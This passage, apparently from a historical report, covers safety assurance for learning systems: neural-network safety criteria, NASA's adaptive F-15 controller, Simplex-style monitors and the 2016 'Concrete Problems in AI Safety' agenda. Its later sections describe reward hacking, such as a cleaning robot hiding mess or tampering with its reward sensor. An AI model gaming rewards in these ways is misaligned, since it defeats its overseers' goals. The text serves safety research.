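In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly of the University of York start with the claim an assessor has to believe, that a network is acceptably safe for a particular function in a particular setting. They divide this claim into four criteria.

| What developers have to show | Evidence they might offer |
|---|---|
| The network performs the intended function, or a safe part of it | Analysis of its internal structure |
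| Its behaviour is predictable, and learning doesn't spoil what was right before | Limits on how learning may change it |
| It tolerates faulty inputs | A filter that detects and suppresses them |
| It produces no hazardous outputs | Monitors or bounds on the output |

A novelty detector could support the third criterion, and a proof like Pulina and Tacchella's could support the fourth. Neither is enough for the first. Kurd and Kelly also ruled out relying on tests alone for that criterion, because an overall error rate doesn't identify the remaining hazards. They wanted evidence about the network itself, not only about how its developers had worked.

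It is sensible to accept a network that performs only part of its function, rather than require developers to show that it has learned all of it. For example, an engine controller that works properly only at moderate altitudes may still be acceptable if the developers have identified the hazards within that range and the aircraft uses another controller outside it.

In hazard analysis, an analyst asks what would happen if each part of a design failed, acted too late or did the opposite of what was intended. The analyst can ask this about a rule such as "if the turbine is hot, add fuel slowly", but would learn nothing useful by asking it about a single weight in a neural network.

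For this reason Kurd and Kelly chose *hybrid* networks, whose structure corresponds to rules that people can read. *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) uses *fuzzy* rules, in which a turbine can be hot to a degree of 0.7 instead of simply hot or not. Training adjusts the numbers that define terms such as "hot". *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) presents a network of this type whose behaviour people can describe in both words and numbers.

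### Feeding hazards back into training

*Safety Lifecycle for Developing Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks* (Kurd and Kelly, 2003) sets out a process for developing such networks. Experts first write down what they know as rules, which they expect to be incomplete and partly wrong. Analysts list the hazards and work out which rules could contribute to them. An algorithm then converts the rules into a network, which the developers train on data. Training can change the rules and add new ones.

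Between rounds of training, another algorithm converts the network back into rules, and the analysts examine what has changed. For example, if the engine data contain few hot starts, training may weaken the rule about adding fuel slowly. The analysts can then restore the rule by hand, or have the developers collect more examples of hot starts and retrain. The cycle repeats until both performance and the hazard analysis are satisfactory. Pulina and Tacchella also fed problems back into training, but their program selected examples by a fixed numerical limit, whereas here a person decides whether a change is dangerous.

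Before the network enters service, the analysts review the rules again and decide how far each could change without creating a hazard. The developers build these limits into the network, which may adjust its numerical parameters within them during use but can't add neurons or rules. Part of the assessor's work therefore stays valid after deployment, much as with Perkins and Barto's controllers. A network with more freedom to learn in flight also needs a running measure of confidence in its output.

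The main weakness of this approach is that the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. If each of six inputs can be low, medium or high, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, which a determined team could review. Ten inputs give 59,049. The same growth makes Zakrzewski's grid impractical, though here it starts from a smaller number. A hybrid network doesn't need a rule for every combination, but analysts then have to consider what it does for combinations without one. The approach is of little use for camera images, because a rule about one pixel is no more meaningful to an analyst than a weight is.

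Rule extraction can also derive rules from an ordinary network after training. Developers can still choose the type of network, but if the rules only approximate it, the analyst may approve a rule that the network doesn't follow. Wang and Chung (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Safety-critical Systems*, reviewed 92 papers and found that interest in this older type of network had fallen sharply over the previous decade, while work on deep networks had grown rapidly. Much of the newer work concerned image classification, where Kurd and Kelly's method is least useful.

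### When the requirement is wrong

In Kurd and Kelly's hazard analysis, analysts are supposed to ask whether the requirement itself leaves out a way of causing harm. A novelty detector takes the training data as given, and a solver takes the property it checks as given, so neither method tests the requirement. This advantage may matter more than hazard analysis's limits of scale. Even so, Kurd and Kelly's fourth criterion defines a hazardous output as one outside a specified set or function, so it protects only against hazards that someone has specified.

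In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin (2024) recounts in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the system had sensed her, but its classification of her changed rapidly during the five seconds before the collision. Each classification may have been a permitted output, so the system could have stayed within a bound on single outputs throughout. A novelty detector might have marked the scene as unusual, but the car would still have needed a safe response, and Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

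Accident investigators also found that the system's designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A proof that the software met its requirements would not have covered such a pedestrian. An analyst who asked where people might walk could have found the omission without examining the network's weights.

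## How was a controller that learns in flight made acceptable?

Analysts can't list every way an aircraft might suffer damage. In 1984 an American B-1A bomber went out of control when its wings changed angle without a matching transfer of fuel. Bosworth (2008), in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, cites the accident as an example of a sudden change that a conventional flight controller could not handle but a learning one might.

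Conventional controllers adapt only in a limited way. The flight computer looks up the controller's *gains*, which set how strongly it responds to an error. Engineers calculate these gains beforehand for each combination of airspeed, altitude and configuration. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, points out that engineers can test each set of gains separately, but that damage to an aircraft can take infinitely many forms. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project therefore tried neural networks that adjusted the controls of a modified F-15B fighter as it flew.

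### Two ways to learn about damage

In the project's first design, engineers trained one network before flight on the intact aircraft's behaviour, and a second network learned corrections in flight. According to NASA's fact sheet, the aim was to map the aerodynamic changes that a failure causes and pass this information to the flight controller.

The second design did not use the map. It compared the F-15's response to the stick with a *reference model*, a formula for how an aircraft with good handling would respond. Three networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, turned the difference into corrections. Each network multiplied its inputs by weights and added up the results. Engineers call this *direct adaptive* control, though the fact sheet uses that name for the first design.

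The networks adjusted each weight by the rule

change in weight = −G × (error × input + L × |error| × weight) × 0.0125 seconds,

where G sets the speed of learning and L pulls the weight back towards zero. The controller could therefore change itself 80 times a second. If testing had to start again after every change, as in Littlewood and Strigini's worst case, an assessor would have an eightieth of a second of evidence about each version.

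The engineers restricted this learning in two ways. A *dead zone* stopped the networks from adapting to small errors. The engineers set its size by flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and adding 20% to the errors they observed. They also capped the size of each weight, which limited the networks' influence on the controls.

### Flying with a frozen tail surface

In 2006 the networks learned in real time while engineers injected failures through the flight control system, according to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. In one test, the software froze the left *stabilator*, one of two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch and roll. Pulling back on the stick then produced only half the expected pitching force and also made the aircraft roll.

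*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports how two test pilots rated the aircraft in formation flight. The table gives their ratings for holding a precise position, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Both pilots gave the aircraft a 2 when nothing was wrong with it.

| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, networks off | Pilot A, networks on | Pilot B, networks off | Pilot B, networks on |
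|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The networks brought no consistent improvement, partly because the pilots were learning too. Pilot A's first rating improved from 5 to 3 with practice alone. During the task, the pilots unconsciously moved the stick diagonally, which changed how pitch and roll affected each other.

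The networks generally improved the response in pitch, and in one case they also cut the unwanted roll by about 30%. But pilot B twice experienced *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses sustain each other.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem mainly to one weight, which fed the aircraft's roll into its pitch control. A larger weight in the roll network would have cancelled the effect, but that weight hardly changed because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation. The dead zone, a precaution against too much learning, had kept the networks from correcting a fault they had learned earlier. A smaller one would have let them respond, but also made them more sensitive to trivial errors.

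The engineers could find this fault because each weight had a physical meaning. They put the recorded weights into a mathematical model of the aircraft, changed one weight at a time, and calculated the effect.

### A wider margin that kept changing

The other test made the aircraft less stable. The F-15 had *canards*, small wings in front of the main ones, which moved automatically as the nose rose or fell. The engineers multiplied this movement by a factor that is normally 1. When the factor was −1.75, the aircraft was barely stable without the networks.

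Control engineers use *stability margins* to measure how close a system is to instability. One margin is how far the strength of the control response can fall before the system becomes unstable. The table gives Bosworth's measurements as percentages, converted from decibels.

| Canard multiplier | Possible fall, networks off | Possible fall, networks on |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% |
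| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not yet flown |

This is much better evidence for learning than the stabilator test. But Bosworth had to calculate the margins with the weights held at their average values, while in flight they kept changing. When a pilot repeated a demanding manoeuvre at −1.5, the weights moved further and one reached its cap. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but the stronger control response reduced a different margin, the one against responding too strongly. More such learning could have set off vibrations in the airframe.

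The networks had no measurement of either margin. They reduced the error they were given, so they would have reacted to a shrinking margin only once it caused oscillations. Bosworth suggested adding the margin to the learning rule, or letting the reference model change so that a damaged aircraft didn't have to respond like an intact one.

### What protected the test pilots

The networks ran on a single research processor with no backup. Limits and safety monitors ran separately, on the processors that handled the flight-critical control laws, and the aircraft could return to its conventional controller. This arrangement suited the experiment because the failures existed only in software, so engineers could cancel a frozen stabilator when they switched off the networks. Returning to the conventional controller would not free a stabilator that had actually jammed.

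Sampath Yerramalla, Bojan Cukic and colleagues also analysed the learning itself. They used a Lyapunov function to show that the errors of the first design's online network settle as it learns from a fixed set of data. The data keep changing in flight, so they also worked on monitors to check the network's stability as it ran.

Jacklin doubted that Lyapunov proofs alone would satisfy a regulator. The proofs rely on equations for the aircraft, and damage can change those equations. Proving that errors will eventually disappear also doesn't show that they will disappear quickly enough to save the aircraft. Most engineers, including those who advise regulators, find the proofs hard to follow.

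Pramod Gupta and Johann Schumann, at NASA's Ames centre, worked on a Confidence Tool that monitors the network as it runs. It uses Bayesian reasoning to estimate how uncertain the network's output is, given what the network has learned. For example, a correction of 5 units that might be off by 0.1 deserves more trust than one that might be off by 4. The method was first meant for frozen networks, which no longer learn, and they extended it to networks that learn in use.

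However, a network can be unsafe even when its learning has settled. The roll weights hardly changed during pilot B's oscillations, so a measure of whether learning had settled might have given no warning. Jacklin also describes a tool for NASA's X-38 spacecraft that measured stability more directly. It moved the control surfaces slightly at chosen frequencies and calculated the stability margins from the response. This would supply the measurement that the F-15's networks lacked, although each result applies only to the controller as it was when measured.

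### The certification gaps

These precautions were enough for test flights, but nobody had certified a learning flight controller for American civil airspace when Jacklin wrote. According to a study by Rockwell Collins and SIFT, the basic reason is that civil certification authorities expect engineers to specify and verify all of a system's correct behaviour before it operates.

Jacklin went through 25 topics in DO-178B and judged six harder for learning controllers: performance requirements, software requirements, the verification plan, test cases, life-cycle data and the overall plan for certification.

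The requirements are difficult partly because the usual measures of performance no longer apply. Even a conventional controller relies on an inexact model of the aircraft. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, lists rivets, dents, paint and dirt among the differences between the model and the real aircraft. Designers use stability margins to show that the controller can tolerate these differences. Jacklin argues that these margins have no clear meaning for a controller whose gains keep changing, and that engineers need a replacement.

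The learning is also hard to test. Different sets of weights can produce the same output, so an assessor can't simply check whether the network has found the right ones. Good control can make learning worse, because once the errors are small, much of what remains is sensor noise, and the weights may start to fit that noise. To prevent this, engineers can add small deliberate disturbances, which make the flight less smooth, or stop the learning when errors are low.

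Simulation can't cover every combination of conditions, for the same reason that Zakrzewski's grid couldn't cover ten inputs. A NASA tool called RASCLE shortened the search for failures by following the direction in which stability fell fastest. This is a good way to find failures, but it can't show that none remain.

Redundancy is also harder to achieve with learning controllers. DO-178B favours two different programs that do the same job. Two learning controllers may reach the same result in different ways, so a device that compares them before they reach it could report a fault when both are working.

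Some developers argued that existing methods could already satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. Jacklin agreed that they could write all the required documents, but said nobody could judge whether the contents were adequate without an earlier approval for comparison. If he was right, part of the gap is a lack of precedent, and careful experiments could help provide that precedent. To deal with the rest, he thought engineers could either give the controller a narrower job or monitor it in flight.

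Researchers kept working on the certification gaps after Jacklin's paper. In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Tiwari (2010) formally verified a direct adaptive control method, using templates for its assumptions and guarantees. Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues argued that another design, L1 adaptive control, could close some of the gaps. But ten years after Jacklin's paper, a NASA talk by Nguyen (2018), *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, still had certification gaps on its agenda.

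### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had already worked out a general way to monitor a controller that nobody can fully verify. In his *Simplex architecture*, which he and his colleagues presented between 1998 and 2001, a complex controller normally runs the system and a simple, verified one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the system. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

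The *recoverable region* contains every state from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. Since the monitor checks only at intervals, it isn't enough for the system to be in this region now. The complex controller may act until the next check only if

every state the system could reach by then is in the recoverable region.

Engineers can often define the region as the states where a Lyapunov function for the simple controller is below a chosen value.

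Suppose a learning controller drives a car towards a wall. It can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, the simple controller brakes at 5, and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. From a speed of v metres per second, the simple controller needs v²/10 metres to stop. In the worst case the learner accelerates fully until the next check, so it may continue only if

distance to the wall ≥ 0.1v + 0.015 + (v + 0.3)²/10.

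The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next check, and the last is its stopping distance from the higher speed. At 20 metres per second, the limit is about 43.2 metres, so the learner keeps control at 44 metres from the wall. At 43 metres, the monitor applies the brakes and the car stops 3 metres from the wall. If the monitor checked only once a second, the limit would be about 74 metres.

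The calculation uses no information about the learner except its maximum acceleration, so the proof would still hold if the learner rewrote itself 80 times a second. This safety function comes from equations that engineers can check beforehand, unlike the one that Hans and colleagues' learner built from experience.

The monitor's equations must still match the road conditions. On a wet surface where the brakes can slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop. If the monitor intervenes at 43 metres, the car will hit the wall at about 27 kilometres an hour. The monitor also has to detect the wall in time. If a person steps out 30 metres ahead, the car is already outside the recoverable region, and switching controllers cannot prevent a collision. A monitor that measures only the distance to solid objects will not protect a passenger's goldfish bowl from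 hard braking, because nobody defined a spill as a hazard.

Damage changes an aircraft's recoverable region, much as rain changes a car's, and the verified controller may no longer be able to fly it. The aircraft also can't simply stop, as a car can. Simplex protects an intact aircraft from its learning controller, but the F-15's neural networks were meant for an aircraft so damaged that its ordinary controller could no longer fly it.

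### Switching to the learner

Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, therefore considers a switch in the opposite direction. A passenger aircraft would fly under conventional control and switch to the learning controller only when conventional control was no longer adequate. A regulator might accept less certainty about the learning controller if the aircraft were otherwise likely to crash, but would worry far more about the switch, which could mistakenly give the learning controller control of a healthy aircraft.

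Automatic protection has endangered flights before. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a violent upset. The aircraft really was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second, but the onboard system treated that rate as implausible and reset part of the electronics, so the pilots lost their instruments during the recovery.

To make the switch more trustworthy, Rushby proposed to derive the monitors from the aircraft's safety case. Part of such a case has the form

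A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C,

which means that if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, the system S satisfies the safety claim C. A monitor can check the assumptions in flight. If one of them fails, the argument for the conventional controller no longer applies, and there is a specific reason to consider the alternative. This isn't evidence that the learner will do better, so the safety case still needs an argument for trying it.

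His worked example is a pair of computers that compare their outputs and report a fault if they differ. An automatic checker looked for ways in which the pair could give a wrong output without reporting a fault. Each one it found exposed a missing assumption, and the final proof needed three:

- If both computers are faulty, their outputs differ.
- If they receive different inputs, their outputs differ.
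- If they receive the same input, it is the correct one.

Engineers can deal with the second assumption by comparing the inputs as well. The third is harder, because the two computers can't detect a wrong value that both of them receive. Rushby acknowledges in *Safety Cases for Adaptive Systems* that not all assumptions are easy to sense.

### What "possibly perfect" means

Rushby calls a monitor *perfect* if it never fails, however long it operates. Assessors can't be certain that a monitor is perfect, but they may be able to give a probability that it is. A 0.999 probability of perfection means that only one of 1,000 similarly engineered systems would be expected ever to fail. This differs from a reliability of 0.999, which means that a system is expected to fail once in every 1,000 demands.

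The distinction helps when engineers combine two components. They can't simply multiply the failure rates of two unreliable programs, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed, but a perfect monitor has no failures that could coincide with another component's. Littlewood and Rushby showed that in suitable designs, engineers can multiply the chance that one component fails by the chance that the other isn't perfect:

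0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001.

By the 3/p rule, direct testing would need about three million failure-free demands to support this claim, compared with 3,000 for the unreliable component alone. This reduction in testing depends on the 0.999 probability that the monitor is perfect. Nobody can watch 1,000 similar monitors for ever to measure that probability, so it comes from experts' judgement of the proof and the safety case. Even a perfect monitor is perfect only with respect to the hazards in the safety case.

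The multiplication only partly applies to a monitor that can activate a learning controller. Rushby found that the monitor's perfection then has the most influence on the result, because a mistaken switch can cause an accident by itself. In the braking example, a false alarm only stops the car early, but on a healthy aircraft it could give control to software that nobody has been able to certify.

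### Monitors for reinforcement learners

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer used verified monitors with a reinforcement learner that had a single model; they later gave the learner several. They started from a proof that certain actions are safe if a given set of equations describes the world correctly. Software then turned the equations into two monitors. One checked that the learner picked an action covered by the proof, and the other checked that the world responded as the equations predicted.

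For example, if a car travelling at 20 metres per second accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for 0.1 seconds, it should travel 2.015 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second. As long as the readings match these predictions, the learner may choose freely among the safe actions. Its choices can improve the car's speed or comfort but can't invalidate the proof. In early experiments, these restrictions also helped the learner find safe policies faster.

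If the readings disagree with the equations, the proof no longer applies, and Fulton and Platzer let the learner try any action. One version of their method rewards the learner for returning to conditions that the equations describe, which reduced the number of unsafe states in their tests. Simplex would instead hand control to the simple controller, but it also offers no guarantee once its model is wrong. Handing over control seems better on a slightly wet road, where early braking still helps, but it may fail on an aircraft with a broken tail.

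### Making the rest of the system safe

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that researchers focus too much on making AI itself safe. They say that if other parts of a system prevent accidents, engineers can treat the AI as a black box, and it doesn't matter whether the AI keeps learning. They cite ASTM's 2021 standard on run-time assurance for aircraft as one way to build such systems.

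Winther and Fredriksen distinguish two cases. In the first, a plant already has an independent safety function, such as a reactor's automatic shutdown. Engineers add a learning controller and keep the old one as a backup, with a monitor to choose between them. A bad decision by the learning controller then mostly causes unnecessary shutdowns, which they treat as a reliability problem. Treating it this way is reasonable only if the monitor keeps shutdowns rare, as the plant example for TR 5469's level C showed.

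In the second case there is no independent safety function, so the monitor and the old controller have to prevent accidents. Engineers have to show that the monitor will detect trouble and switch in time, that the old controller can avoid an unsafe state from the state the aircraft is in at that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can stop it from doing so. If the aircraft is damaged, the old controller may not be able to avoid an unsafe state even if the software works perfectly.

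The monitor can watch the system's condition instead of judging each of the AI's outputs. This gives the AI more freedom, since an unusual action may be harmless, but it leaves less time to respond. For Winther and Fredriksen, the key question is how fast the system can change. A chemical tank that takes ten minutes to overheat gives a monitor plenty of time, whereas an aircraft rolling at 40 degrees a second turns upside down in less than five seconds.

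## How much of the 2016 agenda had been posed before, and was the earlier work used?

By June 2016, engineers had monitors for controllers they couldn't fully verify, and AI researchers had ways to constrain planners and limit the risks that learning systems took. That month, six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of safety problems for modern machine learning. They define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of a real-world AI system. They sort accidents by where in the design process things went wrong, and illustrate each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

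### Five ways for a cleaning robot to fail

Two of the five problems arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective. The robot causes a *negative side effect* if, for example, it knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer. The researchers ask how to prevent this without listing everything the robot mustn't disturb. *Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can switch off its vision, and one that earns reward for cleaning up messes can make new ones.

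*Scalable oversight* is the problem of training a system when the right objective takes too much work to check often. The best measure of a cleaning robot's work might be the user's opinion after a few hours of inspection, but nobody has time to inspect every training run that way. Designers therefore use signals that are easier to check, such as the amount of visible dirt, which the robot can reduce by hiding a mess under the rug.

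The last two problems can arise even if the objective is right. *Safe exploration* means learning without disastrous experiments. The robot should try different ways of mopping, but it shouldn't try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. *Distributional shift* is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it works in. A robot trained on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash pets there with soap.

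| 2016 problem | Closest early work | Difference in assumptions | Precursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | Their planner knew its world and had a list of conditions to protect. The cleaning robot has neither. | Partial |
| Reward hacking | Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998; Shapiro and Shachter, 2002 | The early agents couldn't change how their reward was calculated. The 2016 agent might. | Partial |
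| Scalable oversight | Electric Elves, 2000 | Friday's designers ended up writing its reward themselves. The cleaning robot has to learn from a few expensive judgements. | None |
| Safe exploration | Perkins and Barto, 2002; Hans and colleagues, 2008 | The early learners had few variables, and either known equations or a backup policy. The 2016 learner may fail in ways nobody has foreseen. | Full |
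| Distributional shift | Bishop, 1994 | Bishop's network only made predictions. The 2016 problem includes agents that act on theirs. | Partial |

### How close did the early work come?

Perkins and Barto, like Hans and colleagues, asked how a machine could learn by trial and error without an accident. This is the same problem that Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration in the 2016 agenda, and they describe it as arguably the most studied of their five. They accept that designers can often prevent accidents with a fixed rule, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb when it comes too close to the ground. But they doubt that anyone could write enough such rules for an agent that runs a power grid.

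Weld and Etzioni posed the problem of side effects clearly, but their solution relied on a list of what the robot must not disturb. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) rules out that solution because it requires the robot to avoid side effects without such a list. The paper also raises the objections to the starting-state and inaction baselines that Krakovna and colleagues later took up. For the inaction baseline, it gives the example of a robot carrying a heavy box, which can't safely stop.

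The bicycle that rode in circles is a clear case of reward hacking. It fits the 2016 paper's discussion of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes it. The paper's example is a robot that is rewarded for using bleach and can earn the reward by pouring the bleach down the drain. Shapiro and Shachter's work covers another cause of reward hacking that the paper discusses, a goal that the agent can only partly observe, as with the passenger's goldfish bowl.

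The missing part is tampering. An agent that plays a board game for points could, in principle, interfere with the sensor that counts them. Amodei and colleagues consider this a particularly difficult form of reward hacking to avoid. A potential doesn't prevent it, because the proof assumes that the agent receives the reward the designer specified. They also mention an older example of an unexpected solution, in which an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. They cite two works for such results, from 1997 and 2002.

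No early paper discussed here posed scalable oversight as a general problem, though the Electric Elves project encountered it. The 2016 paper describes the danger as harmful behaviour caused by bad extrapolation from limited samples. Such extrapolation led Tambe's Friday agent to cancel his meeting with the division director. Scerri and colleagues responded by writing the reward function themselves. This is feasible for meetings but much harder for a goal such as a clean office, which people can judge better than they can define.

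Amodei and colleagues suggest *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its runs but has to do well on all of them. In the simplest experiment they propose, an agent would learn to balance a pole while seeing its reward on a random 10% of runs. A cleaning robot might learn from a few detailed inspections that asking "Is the room clean?" is a good substitute for an inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt takes even less effort and still works.

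"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposes building on a 1993 method by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton, in which a top-level agent sets tasks for sub-agents and rewards them for completing them. According to a footnote, the sub-agents may not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as an agent may not serve a person's. Shapiro and Shachter had analysed this principal-agent problem in 2002.

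### Estimating errors without an answer key

Bishop's novelty detector flags unfamiliar inputs. The 2016 paper's goal is a system that often performs well in new conditions and can detect when it is performing badly. Bishop had posed only the problem of detecting bad performance, and counting unfamiliar inputs doesn't measure how many answers are wrong.

One established technique is *importance weighting*. Suppose a speech recognizer trained on recordings that were 90% quiet and 10% noisy, and it gets 2% of words wrong in quiet conditions and 20% in noisy ones. Its average error in training is

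0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

If half the recordings in use are noisy, compared with 10% in training, each noisy training example should count 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each quiet one 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 times. The estimated error is then 11%. The method assumes that the same sound still means the same word, which nobody can check without correct transcripts of recordings from the new conditions. It also fails if the new recordings contain sounds that never occurred in training, because calculating the weight would require dividing by zero.

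Other methods estimate errors from unlabelled data by assuming that some errors are independent. In the simplest case, two equally accurate classifiers answer yes or no, and their errors are independent. If each is right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which can be measured without labels. If they agree 82% of the time, a must be 0.9 (or 0.1, if both are worse than guessing).

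But Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs is a reason to doubt the assumption that errors are independent. Two classifiers that are each 80% accurate agree on 82% of inputs if they are both wrong on 11%. Someone who assumed independence would estimate from that agreement that each has an error rate of 10%, half the true rate. Amodei and colleagues recognise the danger in another context, noting that one bad behaviour might fool several reward functions at once, but they don't cite Knight and Leveson or anything else by Leveson.

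### What the references show

The paper has 170 references. Ninety of them date from 2014 to 2016, and 42 from 1990 to 2010. Most of those 42 concern statistics or machine learning in general, such as methods for classifying text.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions Weld and Etzioni in one sentence near the end, among other calls for work on safety. The sentence says that they asked the AI community, over twenty years earlier, to look for ways to formalize Asimov's law, and that they focused mainly on classical planning. The paper's discussion of side effects doesn't mention them. It credits an informal 2012 discussion of "low impact agents" by Stuart Armstrong, and compares the problem to one that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, the difficulty of specifying efficiently what an action leaves unchanged.

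The paper cites most of the early work on safe exploration indirectly, through two surveys, one by García and Fernández and one by Martin Pecka and Tomas Svoboda. It calls both thorough and gives this as the reason for not reviewing the literature itself. Its short summary includes optimizing for the worst case, which was Heger's criterion, and keeping the probability of very bad performance small, which was Geibel and Wysotzki's approach. Readers have to consult the surveys to find these researchers' names.

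Amodei and colleagues cite neither Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* nor her later work as Spears. They also leave out the safety-related papers by Perkins and Barto, Randløv and Alstrøm, Shapiro and Shachter, and Bishop, and the theorem on potentials by Ng, Harada and Russell. They knew of at least three of these researchers, because they cite Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, written with Richard Sutton, and a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell on inferring rewards from behaviour.

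Amodei and colleagues treat formal safety work on physical systems more generously. They praise the "impressive and successful effort" to verify the aircraft collision avoidance system used across the United States, and cite similar work on road traffic. André Platzer, who later worked on verified monitors for reinforcement learners, is an author of two of the papers they cite. But Amodei and colleagues say this community had paid little attention to modern machine learning, "where formal verification is often not feasible".

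Some ideas from safety engineering came into the 2016 paper through other work. The paper suggests letting an agent explore freely as long as a trusted policy could still recover from the agent's mistakes. For example, a helicopter may dive if it can pull out in time. Sha's Simplex architecture and the safety function of Hans and colleagues are based on the same principle. The paper cites neither, but it does cite reachability analysis from 1999 and 2005, in which control engineers calculated which states a system can reach.

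Its other proposals include a highly reliable "core" agent that keeps the rest of the system behaving reasonably. Littlewood and Strigini had recommended a simple, separate safety subsystem for much the same reason in 1993. The paper also observes that most machine learning systems are only sure to work if conditions in use match those in training, which makes their contract implicit and brittle. Littlewood and Strigini had made the same point about reliability figures for ordinary software.

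Two groups can easily arrive at the same idea when both need a way to contain a component they don't trust, so these similarities don't prove that anyone borrowed an idea or failed to read a paper. But the repetition left out the older papers' results on how much testing such arrangements need.

### Palo Alto, March 2002

The early researchers had chances to form a field of their own. O'Leary's *Verification and Validation of Intelligent Systems* reviews the first five years of an annual workshop on the subject, which began in 1988. The workshop brought together researchers, tool developers and practitioners, and was one of the longest-running at AAAI's conference.

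The symposium *Safe Learning Agents* came closer to the 2016 agenda. AAAI held it in Palo Alto, California, from 25 to 27 March 2002, and Steve Chien gave an invited talk there on learning agents for space exploration. Eight other AAAI symposia ran in parallel, including one on collaborative learning agents, so people interested in learning agents had to choose.

The ten papers AAAI lists include Perkins and Barto on Lyapunov functions, Shapiro and Shachter on value alignment, and the Electric Elves work on adjustable autonomy. Together they dealt with exploration, wrong rewards and when to consult a person. Other titles refer to "social pathologies" of adaptive agents, learning in mission-critical domains, and agents specified in UML, a notation for designing software.

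Bryson and Hauser (2001), in *What Monkeys See and Don't Do*, approached safety through animal behaviour. They argued that "safe" and "adaptive" are generally opposed, since behaviour that can change is almost by definition less reliable than behaviour that can't. Animals seem to have evolved a similar trade-off, because they learn sparingly and under severe constraints. Some adult primates will repeatedly reach for food behind the clear wall of a box that is open at one side. Cotton-top tamarins can solve the problem if they practise with an opaque box first.

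Bryson and Hauser wanted to build agents with similar restrictions. Each agent would learn only within separate modules, so that a bad lesson couldn't do much damage to critical behaviour. This would sometimes make the agent miss a useful trick. Their submission summarised a grant application, and they warned the organisers that they would probably withdraw the submission if they didn't get the grant.

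*Safe Adaptation in an Automotive Vehicle*, by Miller, Massey and Gardner, described a Motorola project that was also just starting. Its Driver Advocate would track whether a driver was paying attention and choose how to warn them, perhaps with a sound if the driver was fiddling with the radio. It would learn new rules from experience. The engineers planned to prove that each new version obeyed a set of constraints, and to monitor any constraint they couldn't prove. They would also run each new version alongside the old one until they trusted it.

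The Motorola paper listed as an open question how much experience would justify that trust. Butler and Finelli had calculated part of the answer nine years earlier, at least for an agent that stopped learning during the test. The paper cites two works on agents and two on machine learning, but none on software reliability. It is only a short position paper, but it suggests that the gap between AI and safety engineering already existed in 2002.

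The participants also disagreed about what "safe" meant. For Perkins and Barto, a safe agent reached its goal region; for Shapiro and Shachter, it served its user; and for the advocates of logic, it was predictable. Miller and colleagues called their agent safe if its advice didn't make the driver more likely to choose wrongly.

### From one workshop to the next

The next meeting, a December 2004 workshop on verifying, validating and testing learning systems, had different participants and a different literature. It was held in Whistler, Canada, as part of NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. According to a footnote in the interview with MIRI, the organisers included Gupta and Schumann, who had worked on the Confidence Tool for NASA's learning flight controller.

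Sheldon and Mili (2004), in *Characterizing Software Quality Assurance Methods*, reported widespread agreement at the time that existing verification technology didn't apply to online learning. They proposed a common form for the results of different methods:

P(S ≥ R | A) = p,

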